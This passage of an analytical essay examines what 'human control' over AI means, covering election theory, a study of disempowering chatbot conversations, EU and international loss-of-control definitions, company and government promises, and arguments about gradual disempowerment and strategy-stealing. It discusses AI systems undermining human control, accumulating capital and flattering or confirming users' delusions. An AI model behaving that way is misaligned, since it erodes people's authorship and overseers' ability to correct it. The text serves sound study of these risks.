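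*Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* (Ingham, 2016) examines the same problem in elections. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that the people do not rule in a democracy, because most of them have no definite opinions on policy and politicians manufacture the opinions they do have. Ingham accepts this description of voters for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows. He compares the people to an autocrat with a persuasive adviser. The adviser can talk the autocrat into believing anything about a policy's effects, but the policy still goes ahead only if the autocrat wants it to, which is why the adviser bothers to persuade him. Policy can therefore depend on what people want even when someone else has shaped what they want.

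Ingham concedes that people who control policy in this way may lose control of what they hoped to achieve with it. A man who knows nothing about finance can have full control over his investments while a self-serving adviser talks him into bad ones. He then has much less control over when he can retire.

The adviser could also be persuasive enough to make the autocrat want whatever policy the adviser chose. Ingham says that the adviser then controls policy through the autocrat. So the people rule only if policy depends on their will and no other person or group has what he calls dominating control over that will.

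Ingham doesn't count every opening for manipulation as dominating control. An autocrat who asks experts for advice gives them some chance to mislead him, but we would still say that he rules. Ingham thinks we should judge voters who listen to politicians in the same way. He uses research on how voters follow their parties to distinguish dominating control from ordinary influence. In one American experiment, more Republicans supported expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, after reading a made-up claim that their party did. But they may have been responding reasonably to a signal from politicians who shared their values. If the party had backed a massive expansion of welfare, many of them would probably have stopped trusting the signal. Rival parties also pull their supporters in different directions, so even a party that controlled its own voters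 might not control the whole public.

Much of this defence depends on competition. Ingham expects that if leaders of every party agreed on a policy with no independent support, someone could win votes by opposing it. The planner that runs the news has no rival to do that. Competing AI systems might provide such a rival, but less reliably if their developers had trained them in similar ways and they all leaned in the same direction.

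### What people hand over to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a loss of authorship in individual lives. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models screen, rate and summarise the conversations. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and a third is Duvenaud.

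They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom shows someone's values, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm, on a scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as expressions of regret.

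| Category | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or makes things up | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | none found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves decisions and personal messages to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

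These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of use.

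Value judgements bear most directly on who chooses the goals. In the conversations rated moderate or severe, users nearly always asked for a verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely argued with the answer. The AI told some of them that a partner was toxic or that they should leave, without helping them work out what they wanted from a relationship. In the action category, some people sent messages the AI had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

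These users got what they asked for, so their preferences decided what the assistant wrote. But the resulting judgements and messages may not really have been their own. Many people would disown a choice once they saw how they had come to make it. However, most of those who had acted on a distorted belief still held it and expressed no regret, so using regret to judge whether a choice was someone's own would miss some of the most important cases.

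The assistants most often distorted reality by agreeing with what users already believed. That would push different people in different directions, so the findings don't show an AI with dominating control over what people think. But user approval may be a poor safeguard. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, so training an assistant to win approval might encourage the pattern. These conversations also appeared to make up a larger share of the rated set in late 2025 than in late 2024. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

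The rates are rough estimates. When the model's ratings were checked against people's, more than 95 per cent were within one level, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Actual harm is probably undercounted, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

### Whether it matters who decides

Two countries could have the same incomes, schools and laws even though a planner chose them in one and the citizens chose them in the other. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter would consider the two equally good places to live, but someone who values self-rule for its own sake would prefer the second, even if daily life were the same in both.

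We can also ask what self-rule is worth when it makes outcomes worse. If the 100 adults decide about expansion themselves and get it wrong one year in five, each owner receives 10 in four of those years and 3 in the other, or 8.6 a year on average. A reliable planner would provide 10 every year. If an owner would give up some of the extra 1.4 to keep the decision in human hands, and not just as insurance against the planner going wrong, that owner values having humans decide for its own sake.

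Cohen thought Sen went too far in this direction. He accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of life, in which people do well only through their own active choices, and argued that what matters is the good things people have, however they came to have them. Pettit expects a similar reply from the philosopher Richard Arneson. On this view, what counts is being fed and healthy, and the freedom to go without is a luxury if protecting it leaves people worse fed. Davidson, who welcomes a world in which AI makes most of the decisions, also emphasizes whether those decisions are good.

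Pettit answers that Sen's ideal was never athletic, because people's preferences can be decisive while others do the work. He finds something appalling in forcing people to live well but doesn't expect that to persuade critics like Arneson. He relies more on the case of a generous ruler, whose subjects may have to flatter him however well he feeds them, seriously damaging their standing as persons. This is a strong argument that people's preferences should be decisive, and that being given what they want is not enough. It gives less support to the further requirement of authorship, because people who could firmly hold a planner to their wishes would not need to flatter it.

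Another argument for self-rule is that it protects people's interests. Gilens and Page consider the objection that elites may know better than poorly informed voters which policies would benefit everyone. They reply that ordinary citizens generally know their own values and interests pretty well, and that experts are not always willing to work for the common good. They conclude that the public will probably look after its own interests more reliably than anyone else could. This conclusion is about who makes better decisions, so evidence could show it to be wrong. If an AI proved to understand people's interests better than they did and served them faithfully, this argument would support letting the AI decide.

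Such evidence would not refute the case for self-rule as valuable in itself, which the philosophers Adam Lovett and Jake Zuehl defend in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*. The obvious objection is that one citizen's vote almost never changes a result, so a country's laws are no more up to that citizen than the planner's would be. Lovett and Zuehl answer that authorship can be joint, as when two people write a song together and both are its authors even though neither controls every line. Citizens might be joint authors of their laws in a similar way.

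It is less clear whether joint authorship covers citizens who voted against a law and still hate it. A songwriter who dislikes the result can leave the band, which is easier than leaving a country. Joint authorship also seems to need some shared intention, and the committee that voted on the water system shows how hard that can be to find. An opponent could add that few people want to be joint authors of everything, and that many would happily leave sewage standards to a planner while insisting on deciding what their children learn at school.

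People could also choose an arrangement without making each decision under it. If the 100 adults voted to appoint the planner, they would have decided to have one, even though the planner chose the policy of restraint. How long the arrangement remained their choice would depend on its terms. A vote every five years would let them reconsider whether they wanted a planner and what it should aim for. If the first vote were permanent, nobody in the country would have chosen the planner once the original voters had died.

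## What published definitions and promises of human control cover

Most official texts on AI risk define loss of control but don't define control itself. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research compared these definitions in their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found that they differ on basic points. Some require an AI more intelligent than people, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. Some are about losing control and others about losing oversight, and they differ on whether people could ever regain control. Definitions from other industries did not help. In road safety, loss of control can mean that a car leaves the driver's intended path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data.

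Stix and colleagues looked most closely at two definitions developed through wide consultation, one from the European Union and one from an international panel of experts, but even these two cover different things.

### The European Union's definition

The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats loss of control as the risk that humans will lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

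The word "ability" makes this a definition of counterfactual control. A company that never uses the off switch keeps control as long as the switch works, and "reliably" rules out a switch that works only when the model cooperates. It isn't clear how many of the three abilities a company must lose before it has lost control. A company that can shut a model down but can no longer retrain it has lost control only if losing one ability is enough.

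The word "humans" is just as open to interpretation. Suppose a company publishes the files needed to run its model and 1,000 people download them. Each of them can shut down their own copy, but nobody can shut down all the copies. Whether humans can still shut down the model depends on whether someone must be able to stop every copy. The glossary leans towards requiring this, because it generally counts all the versions that together create the risk as one model.

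The definition also covers only human control of the model. If a president used an obedient AI to seize a country, this would not count as a loss of control, because the president could direct, modify and shut down the AI throughout. The Code of Practice specifies loss of control as one of four risks for every company that signs, but it mentions concentration of power only among the examples that companies draw on when they compile their own list of further risks.

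Another of the four is harmful manipulation, which includes the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations. That comes close to describing what the planner did when it ran the news and persuaded all 100 adults to want what it had already chosen. So the EU gives some protection to authorship, though not in its entry on loss of control.

### "Outside of anyone's control"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Scientists used nearly the same words in a statement from the July 2025 Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign researchers. The statement, as Stix and colleagues quote it, adds that such systems would pose catastrophic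 and existential risks. The overlap is not surprising, since IDAIS lists Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, among the signatories.

The word "anyone" sets a very low bar for staying in control, because each AI only needs somebody in command of it. The country of 100 adults meets this standard, although 95 of them direct no AI. A world in which one person commanded every AI would meet it too.

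This is reasonable for a chapter about AI systems that evade people, and other parts of the Safety Report deal with people who misuse AI. But under this definition, "no loss of control has occurred" can be true in a dictatorship. The next IDAIS statement, signed in London in 2026, includes a risk that the definition leaves out. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that groups with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The AI in those attacks would be under someone's control, and the signatories are worried about who would have that control. They mention loss of control only as a future challenge.

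The Safety Report also allows that someone might deliberately design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control. In doing so, that person would exercise control but end everyone's counterfactual control, much as the five owners did when they made a deal that nobody could revise.

The wording about recovery has changed since the previous edition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the earlier version, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Suppose a city could take its water supply back from an AI by going three months without running water. The old wording might not have counted that as a loss of control, because the city has a clear path to recovery. The new wording could, because it covers recovery that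 is "extremely costly". That is an improvement, since a way to regain control does little for people if using it would harm them too much. But "extremely costly" needs a threshold, and the definition needs to specify whose losses count, because a shutdown might ruin the company that runs the AI and do little harm to everybody else.

A footnote narrows the definition further to active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. The chapter sets aside passive loss, in which people gradually lose control by relying too heavily on AI. A separate chapter on human autonomy covers some of that material. It discusses how poor or biased information can distort how people form beliefs and values, and suggests "reliance drills" to check whether staff depend too much on AI. It treats the idea that such effects could add up across a whole society as highly speculative. Gradual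 disempowerment therefore falls mostly outside the chapter on loss of control, and the experts' conclusions there give little support to either optimism or pessimism about it.

The Shanghai scientists said more about what control is for. A Chinese line on the IDAIS site gives the aim as ensuring that advanced AI is aligned and under human control, to protect human well-being. The scientists asked governments to require safety assurances from developers, called for global red lines that AI must never cross, and recommended building systems to be safe from the start. An international body would support the red lines, so states acting together would have some control over what developers build. The scientists also wanted AI to stay aligned with "human intentions and values", but the summary of their meeting does not explain whose values should take priority when people disagree.

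### Measuring control by the damage

Stix and colleagues responded to the muddle by sorting losses of control into degrees. They took 12 scenarios from the literature and placed each on two axes. One is severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and the other is persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. They used economic impact as a stand-in for both. This gave them three categories:

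- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

Persistence is a useful measure of counterfactual control because it comes in degrees. Severity instead measures what happens to people, regardless of whether they had any part in deciding it.

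The difference matters for the planner that blocked expansion and kept all 100 adults content. Each owner was 7 a year better off under it than without it, so it did no economic damage in those years. It would score close to zero on both axes even if nobody could have overruled it. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it is too uncertain for their method, so their graph has no place for a future in which people live comfortably but can change nothing. They wanted a tool that officials could use now, and damage is much easier to estimate than powerlessness. The omission reflects that choice of method and is not evidence that comfortable people always keep control.

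Barrett and colleagues' method, borrowed from engineers who work on aircraft and other safety-critical systems, could include such a future. Users first list the losses they want to prevent, so what counts as losing control depends on who writes the list. Barrett and colleagues suggest authoritarian control as one possible entry. Users then map who or what is supposed to keep the system within safe limits and look for ways that could fail. The researchers also point out that a system can become hazardous even when each AI in it operates exactly as it was trained, as when five obedient firms overloaded one power grid.

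The table applies the four distinctions to these texts.

| Text | Which humans | Share of influence or steering | Deciding or being able to | Getting or choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | "Humans", unspecified | Steering of a model | Being able to | Manipulation is a separate risk |
| Safety Report | Anyone at all | Steering of AI systems | Being able to, at a bearable cost | Left to the chapter on autonomy |
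| Shanghai statement | Anyone at all | Steering of AI systems | Being able to | Well-being is the aim |
| Stix and colleagues | Those harmed, whoever is in charge | Neither | Being able to stop the harm | Getting, measured by damage |

None of the four rows measures how much influence people have over their society, or the direction in which that influence takes it. A company could satisfy all four by keeping firm control of its own systems.

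### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues find that this literature seldom defines control. In their account, being in control means both setting attainable goals and reliably reaching them. They add that reliable success can't come from chance alone, so people who get what they want by luck are not in control.

Their account separates the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach it. These can overlap, as when a teacher sets a goal for a class and is also part of the means of reaching it. An entity is in control if four conditions hold, which a delivery company can illustrate:

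1. It can set goals and reset them. If snow closes a road, the company can send a parcel by another route or promise a later date.
2. It has a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The company finds out that the road is closed, chooses what to do and gets word to the driver.
3. It has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A company with one van can't cope with a week of breakdowns.
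4. The goals of its parts are sufficiently aligned with its own. Drivers must want to deliver the parcels on time, though it doesn't matter to the company if they also want to learn the guitar.

The five owners who all expand fail the fourth condition as a group. Each has a loyal AI and a working firm, but their goals conflict over the power grid they share. Readers can use the framework to find this fault without blaming any machine, which they could not do with the official definitions.

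It also allows humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company that let an AI assistant take over much of its customer service. In its first month, the assistant handled a reported 2.3 million conversations and settled routine questions in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for people. Klarna slowed its hiring, but then service got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. The company had lost some of its ability to keep customers satisfied, and the assistant hadn't gained that ability.

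Several organisations can lose control together in this way. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for connecting businesses' software to language models. A fault at one of the three could disrupt thousands of customers at once without putting anyone else in charge, so people can lose control even when no AI has taken it.

Under such a broad definition, people lose control all the time. Chin and colleagues accept this, and count missing a train as an example. They keep the definition from becoming absurd by ranking goals. A tourist stuck in traffic may have lost control over catching a flight but can save the holiday by booking a later flight, whereas a tourist who refuses to change the plan may lose both. Anyone who warns that humans are losing control therefore needs to name the goal, because a warning about a minor goal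 may be true but not very important.

The definition is harder to apply to an AI that grants every request but that nobody could overrule. People who live with it can set goals, reset them and reach them, and Chin and colleagues state that humans need not control AI systems to be in control of what they care about. These people therefore seem to be in control under this definition, but not under Pettit's, because they depend on the AI's continued favour. The two accounts could be reconciled if "reliably" meant that people would still reach their goals even if the AI stopped helping. But Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what that word means.

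### How humanity sets a goal

Chin and colleagues apply the four conditions at three scales: the individual, the coordinated group, such as a company or a state, and humanity. They are clearer than the official texts about who has control. For example, they recognise that a government can use AI to strengthen its own control in ways that harm its citizens.

Their definition is hardest to apply at the largest scale, to humanity as a whole. It requires an entity to set goals, but humanity, they write, has no central authority and no explicit objectives, and its goals "are not set but emerge" as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another. Either humanity has never met this first condition, or goals that emerge must count as goals that are set.

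Chin and colleagues accept goals that nobody has stated and that an observer infers from behaviour. The field of mathematics, for example, seems to aim at discovering mathematical truths, though it never formally adopted that aim. Inferring a shared goal this way is plausible for mathematicians, who mostly want something similar from their work, but much less plausible for humanity. An observer who inferred humanity's goals from the nuclear arms race would conclude that it wanted more warheads. Chin and colleagues count such races as failures, which makes sense only if humanity had a better goal that the race defeated. They suggest that this goal is the general betterment of the species, but they give no rule for telling which of humanity's actions reveal its goals and which are mistakes.

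Their more concrete examples come from diplomacy. They suggest that the United Nations acted on humanity's behalf when it set the Millennium Development Goals and later the Sustainable Development Goals, and that a large proportion of humanity agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. States followed a procedure in these cases, but that doesn't explain how a goal becomes the goal of people whose government signed without asking them, or what humanity wants when large states refuse to sign.

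The gap affects one of their main worries about AI, which is that systems that choose what people read could pull collective goals away from "the ideals humanity, on aggregate, would actually choose". As evidence they cite an experiment that Gauthier and colleagues ran in 2023 with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the change lasted after they went back to a chronological feed. This is good evidence that a feed can move opinions. But to call the movement a drift away from what humanity would choose, someone must first combine the original opinions, and the result can depend on the method used, as it did for the committee that voted on the water system.

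A decision procedure may be too much to ask for, since Pettit's middle position doesn't require a joint plan. But that position relies on institutions that let citizens object and get an answer. Chin and colleagues describe the formation of humanity's goals as a process "that no one designs and no one owns", and a person who dislikes its direction has nowhere to complain. They sensibly recommend that humanity change its goals slowly and check that the new ones are beneficial, but they don't say who would do the checking. They describe how a species' goals shift but don't explain how humanity sets one.

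### Promises from governments

Promises of control tend to be shorter than definitions and no more exact. UN News (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General said in July 2026 that "humans must keep control over every life-and-death decision". This is a demand for exercised control over only one kind of decision, and a different person could make each decision. A general who orders an unlawful strike satisfies the demand. An officer who approves an AI's list of targets at the rate of one every 72 seconds also meets its wording, unless "control" requires that the officer would notice a reason to refuse.

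Chinese officials have more often described a power to intervene. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to coordinate on AI, collects their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. The April 2026 edition includes a call to ensure that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments". This is a plain example of counterfactual control. It doesn't commit anyone to making everyday decisions, and it doesn't specify who could press the button. If any government could, one could halt systems that the rest of the world relied on, but if all governments had to agree, they might not do so in time.

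In the July edition, MIRI quotes Xi Jinping's call at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". "Always" is more demanding than "at critical moments", but the measures he listed are ways to notice trouble and step in, so he is promising the ability to intervene. "Human" control excludes control by machines, but it could mean control by a public that can hold its government to account or by a government that answers to nobody.

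The Chinese word for "controllable" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that in Chinese policy it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A system can be controllable in one of these senses and not in another. An American model running in a Chinese hospital might remain fully under its American developer's control and still be uncontrollable in the third sense, because people in the United States could switch it off.

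Arcesati thinks that Xi's explicit mention of "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems going wrong, and describes it as his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. She also points to an essay that the Communist Party's main theory journal published the day before the speech. Taken at face value, the essay leans towards a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power, which would cover authorship as well as the ability to stop a machine. But the essay does not bind the government, and another contributor to the forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, notes that China so far places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

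### Promises from companies

Suleyman's statement about keeping humanity in control commits Microsoft only to exploring how to do so, which it could do for years without finding an answer. The statement also specifies no way for humanity to communicate its wishes to Microsoft, so Microsoft could decide on humanity's behalf without contradicting it.

Other companies have made narrower commitments in their safety policies, several of which Chin and colleagues summarise. Meta focuses on its own ability to understand and oversee its systems. Google DeepMind considers whether its models could undermine human control, and xAI measures tendencies such as deception and flattery. The Korean company NAVER reviews a model's capabilities whenever its performance improves a lot. Given access, outsiders could check most of these commitments, unlike a promise about humanity. Passing all the checks would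 show that each company still controlled its own models, and the five owners in the country of 100 adults could pass them all.

OpenAI's policy of March 2026, under which its models serve the people who instruct them and not humanity at large, was the most specific about whose wishes count. When a user gets a particular answer because they asked for it, their preference is decisive, at least over that answer. But OpenAI can rewrite the policy, so users keep this control only as long as the company allows it or something outside the company, such as a law or a rival product, forces the company to maintain it. The policy is also about single requests, and does not address what happens if models faithfully follow millions of them and few of the users want the combined result.

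## The argument that aligned AI keeps humans in control

When a company's models obey their users, that shows something about those models. Optimists draw a larger conclusion from the same kind of obedience, namely that humans will remain in control of their future. Few people set out the whole argument at once, but its usual parts fit together like this:

1. Each AI serves its principal.
2. The principals are human.
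3. Humans own the capital and hold the public offices.
4. So humans keep their share of influence, even after AI does most of the work.
5. So humans remain in control.

The word "control" appears only in the last line, but each step brings in a different sense of it.

| Step | Sense of "control" |
|---|---|
| Each AI serves its principal | Someone directs each AI |
| The principals are human | Some human directs each AI |
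| Humans own the capital and hold the offices | Some humans, perhaps very few, hold resources that usually bring influence |
| Humans keep their share | Humans' fraction of all influence does not fall |
| Humans remain in control | To most readers, people in general steer their society and could change its course |

The last step assumes the most. The five owners who all expand have all the influence in their country and still can't prevent a result that all five dislike, so a secure share of influence doesn't guarantee any ability to steer the outcome. The argument also moves from a claim about some humans to a claim about people in general, with no premise to connect them. Even the claim that the principals are human needs support, because many AIs will work for a company or a ministry, and how far any person directs those organizations is an open question.

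### Davidson's version

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most careful version of the argument, although he calls the piece very rough and spent only a couple of days on it. He responds to the paper by Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues, mainly disputing the idea that every human, including the most powerful, would lose power even if AI were aligned.

Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages. But some will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, competition may push their wages down to roughly the cost of the computers they run on, because anyone can run more AIs when AI wages are high. If AI wages stay well above that cost, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

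A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that the point about low wages would also prove that monkeys have nothing to fear from a human economy, since humans would multiply until they earned only enough to live on. Davidson answered that AIs with no spare income can't save or shape demand. He added that an AI economy would supply humans, whereas nothing in the human economy is set up to supply monkeys. The discussion then turned to AIs that earn more than they cost to run and invest the difference, as growing companies do. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect humans to have more money than AIs, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

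Davidson's argument about the state relies on formal power. The leaders of the main states and AI companies can give orders, and he sees no reason why they would lose that ability if AI did what they asked. They could also ask a truthful AI whether their current course would lead them to lose power. If so, they would have a strong motive to agree on a different course, and only a few people would need to agree. He thinks repeated dealings would make their cooperation stable, much as the threat of retaliation can restrain the five owners. As a worst case, he imagines leaders waiting in a bunker, or as scanned brains, while their AIs compete, and later taking charge of whatever those AIs have won.

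Kulveit replied that people can keep power formally while losing it in practice, since much of what happens in Britain is done in the name of a king who decides very little of it. He also asked whom a government's AIs would serve. If they serve the state in general, officials may end up rubber-stamping decisions that no human really controls. If they serve the president personally, a republic turns into something like a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials losing power in this way wouldn't see it coming and change the AIs' goals.

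Another reader thought kings were a bad example of losing power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so later monarchs had good reason to give way peacefully. This history shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power behind it, but not that rulers fail to notice when they are losing power.

Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment has been solved, but he guesses that they are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". He gives no calculation, and it isn't clear whether he is comparing them with the two dangers combined or with either one. If he means the two combined, and their combined chance were 30 per cent, the chance of all humans losing power despite solved alignment would be about 3 per cent.

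Davidson's guess is no comfort to most people because, as he acknowledges, the outcomes he considers more likely include extreme power concentration. He expects only a small fraction of humans to own significant capital, and he accepts that states may stop serving citizens whose work has no economic value.

Davidson also tries to make the best case against his own view. Suppose developers know how to make truthful AI, but customers prefer AI that flatters them and governments prefer AI that justifies their policies. Companies might then stop offering truthful AI and avoid admitting this even to themselves, so nobody at the top gets a warning. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely. He argues that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that this habit may carry over to other questions. A company's employees would also have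 strong reasons to want the truth.

### From keeping a share to liking the results

Davidson first judges control by shares, writing that the human fraction stays constant if all income goes to human owners. Later, when he considers a world where people make almost none of the decisions, he switches to outcome satisfaction, or whether the decisions are good for humans or what humans would have wanted.

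He uses "control" in both senses within a few lines. He writes that aligned AI could "increase our effective control of the situation" and that it could be a grave mistake "not to hand over control" to it. If the word meant the same thing both times, people would be increasing their control by giving it away. The passage makes sense if they give up exercised control and get more of what they want in return.

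Davidson says plainly that AI will do nearly all the deciding. He welcomes this because he thinks humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and he compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. So he isn't equivocating when he changes the standard from whether people decide things to whether they will like the results. The change reflects his stated view about what is valuable, which a critic who thinks self-rule matters in itself can reject.

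Davidson doesn't say which should take priority when the decisions that are good for people differ from the ones they would have wanted. He argues that if humans own wealth or hold formal power, and truthful AI explains their interests to them, they can push for decisions that are good for them. This works for people who have the wealth or power, but everyone else has to rely on those people's goodwill or on some other way of influencing them. Davidson's argument therefore supports the claim that some humans will get what they want, but it needs a further premise about distribution to support a similar claim about most people.

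### Whether owners can keep their share

According to the argument from capital ownership, humans can live off an AI economy, and keep their place in it, simply because they own it. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares these owners with Europe's landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed huge investments that they were well placed to make. Yet within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best, in many countries without violence.

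One reason was that the most profitable capital changed from land to factories and railways. Aristocrats could in principle have invested in everything, but most of the growth came from new firms, which are hard to identify early and often need little outside money. Investors also can't capture all the value of something they don't fully understand, so some of it goes to the people who run the business. AIs that run businesses could likewise keep some of the value, invest it and grow rich themselves.

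*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* warns that even a 1 per cent leak per round of growth would keep reducing the original owners' share. Suppose humans start with all the capital, and all capital earns the same return. Each time the economy doubles, a fixed part of the gains on humans' capital leaks to AIs, which keep all the gains on their own capital. The humans' share then falls with each doubling, and a larger leak makes it fall faster.

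| Part of human gains that leaks to AIs | Human share after 10 doublings | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

With a 1 per cent leak, the economy would have to double 139 times before the human share fell below half, so a small leak matters only after immense growth. A 50 per cent leak cuts the share to 6 per cent in ten doublings, but humans still end up 58 times richer than when they started. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* accepts that nearly everyone could live in great abundance while humanity's share fell toward zero. Whether someone sees that future as a disaster or a triumph could therefore depend on whether they care about humanity's share or its living standards.

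The calculation assumes that AIs can own things, and Davidson asks why they would. Competition gives people a reason to let AIs make money without supervision, but no obvious reason to let them keep it. Even *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* finds little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AIs, and predicts that they will come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. If AIs own nothing, all the gains stay with humans, though wealth still shifts from some humans to others.

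The economist Philip Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that when workers and machines need each other, building more machines raises wages, which has helped to limit inequality. Once machines can do all the work, that limit disappears. Restrepo (2025) similarly concludes that AGI would eventually push labour's share of income to zero. Most people would then live on what they owned or what others gave them. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell, and in 2022 about 42 per cent had no stocks.

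Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...* discusses the argument that AI might stop inequality from growing if it gave everyone equally good investment advice, because everyone would then earn the same return and keep the same relative wealth. Trammell expects the gaps to widen, because some people save more than others and because large investors can buy into private companies that small investors can't. Humans would still own everything, but without redistribution, he thinks, nearly all of it would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and in particular to those among them who saved the most.

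### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) makes an earlier, more general claim about whether humans could keep their share of influence in a world with some unaligned AI. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for.

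The name comes from game theory. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

The assumption supports an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans, with the help of aligned AI, control the rest. The humans could be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does, each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans together should expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence.

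Christiano listed ways the assumption could fail. AIs and institutions may be easier to build for goals that are easy to measure, and simple goals may be easier to coordinate around. Humans may also need to stay alive and clear-headed to work out what they want, whereas an AI with a fixed goal does not. Solving alignment would make it possible to train AIs for goals that are hard to measure, which would remove the first problem, but it would do less about the others.

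Threats are another exception. Taylor treats one side's loss as the other side's gain, but a war can leave both worse off. Suppose people and an unaligned AI each control 50 units of resources. A war would destroy half of everything and leave each side with 25. But people would also count the deaths as a loss of 20, so the outcome of a war would be worth only 5 to them. Avoiding the war therefore saves 70 in total. If the two sides split that saving equally, people end up with 40 and the AI with 60. People can make the same threat as the AI, but they gain less from it because they would lose more in a war.

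The same thing could happen between two groups of humans with perfectly aligned AIs, if one group cared less about casualties. That group would get 60 per cent and the other 40, and the human share would still be 100 per cent.

People can lose more by copying a strategy than they gain from it. If two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5 per cent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half its income, the spenders will have only about 8 per cent of the total after 100 years. The spenders could have kept half by never spending anything, but most people want wealth partly to spend it.

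Davidson notes a different limit in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. A minority who care about the long-run future might keep their share of the world's wealth by copying successful investors. But if a vote decides how to use the resources of space, the majority wins because it has more votes, and the minority can't copy that advantage.

In the comments on the 2019 post, the researcher Wei Dai pointed out that people sometimes use the assumption to mean that humans could keep their influence, and sometimes to mean that the outcome would also be acceptable. Dai thought that he and Christiano had both slid between the two meanings. The difference matters because people could keep their influence and then waste it. Christiano shared this worry, and gave the example of people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

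Dai also saw a conflict between keeping AI correctable and keeping it competitive. An AI that respects its user's mistakes may lose to one that pursues its goal without making any. Christiano replied that the AI should follow what its user would prefer on reflection, which includes staying informed and in control. That would make the AI more competitive, but more would depend on its prediction of what the user would think, so people might have to give up some authorship to keep their share.

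### Legal protection without dominance

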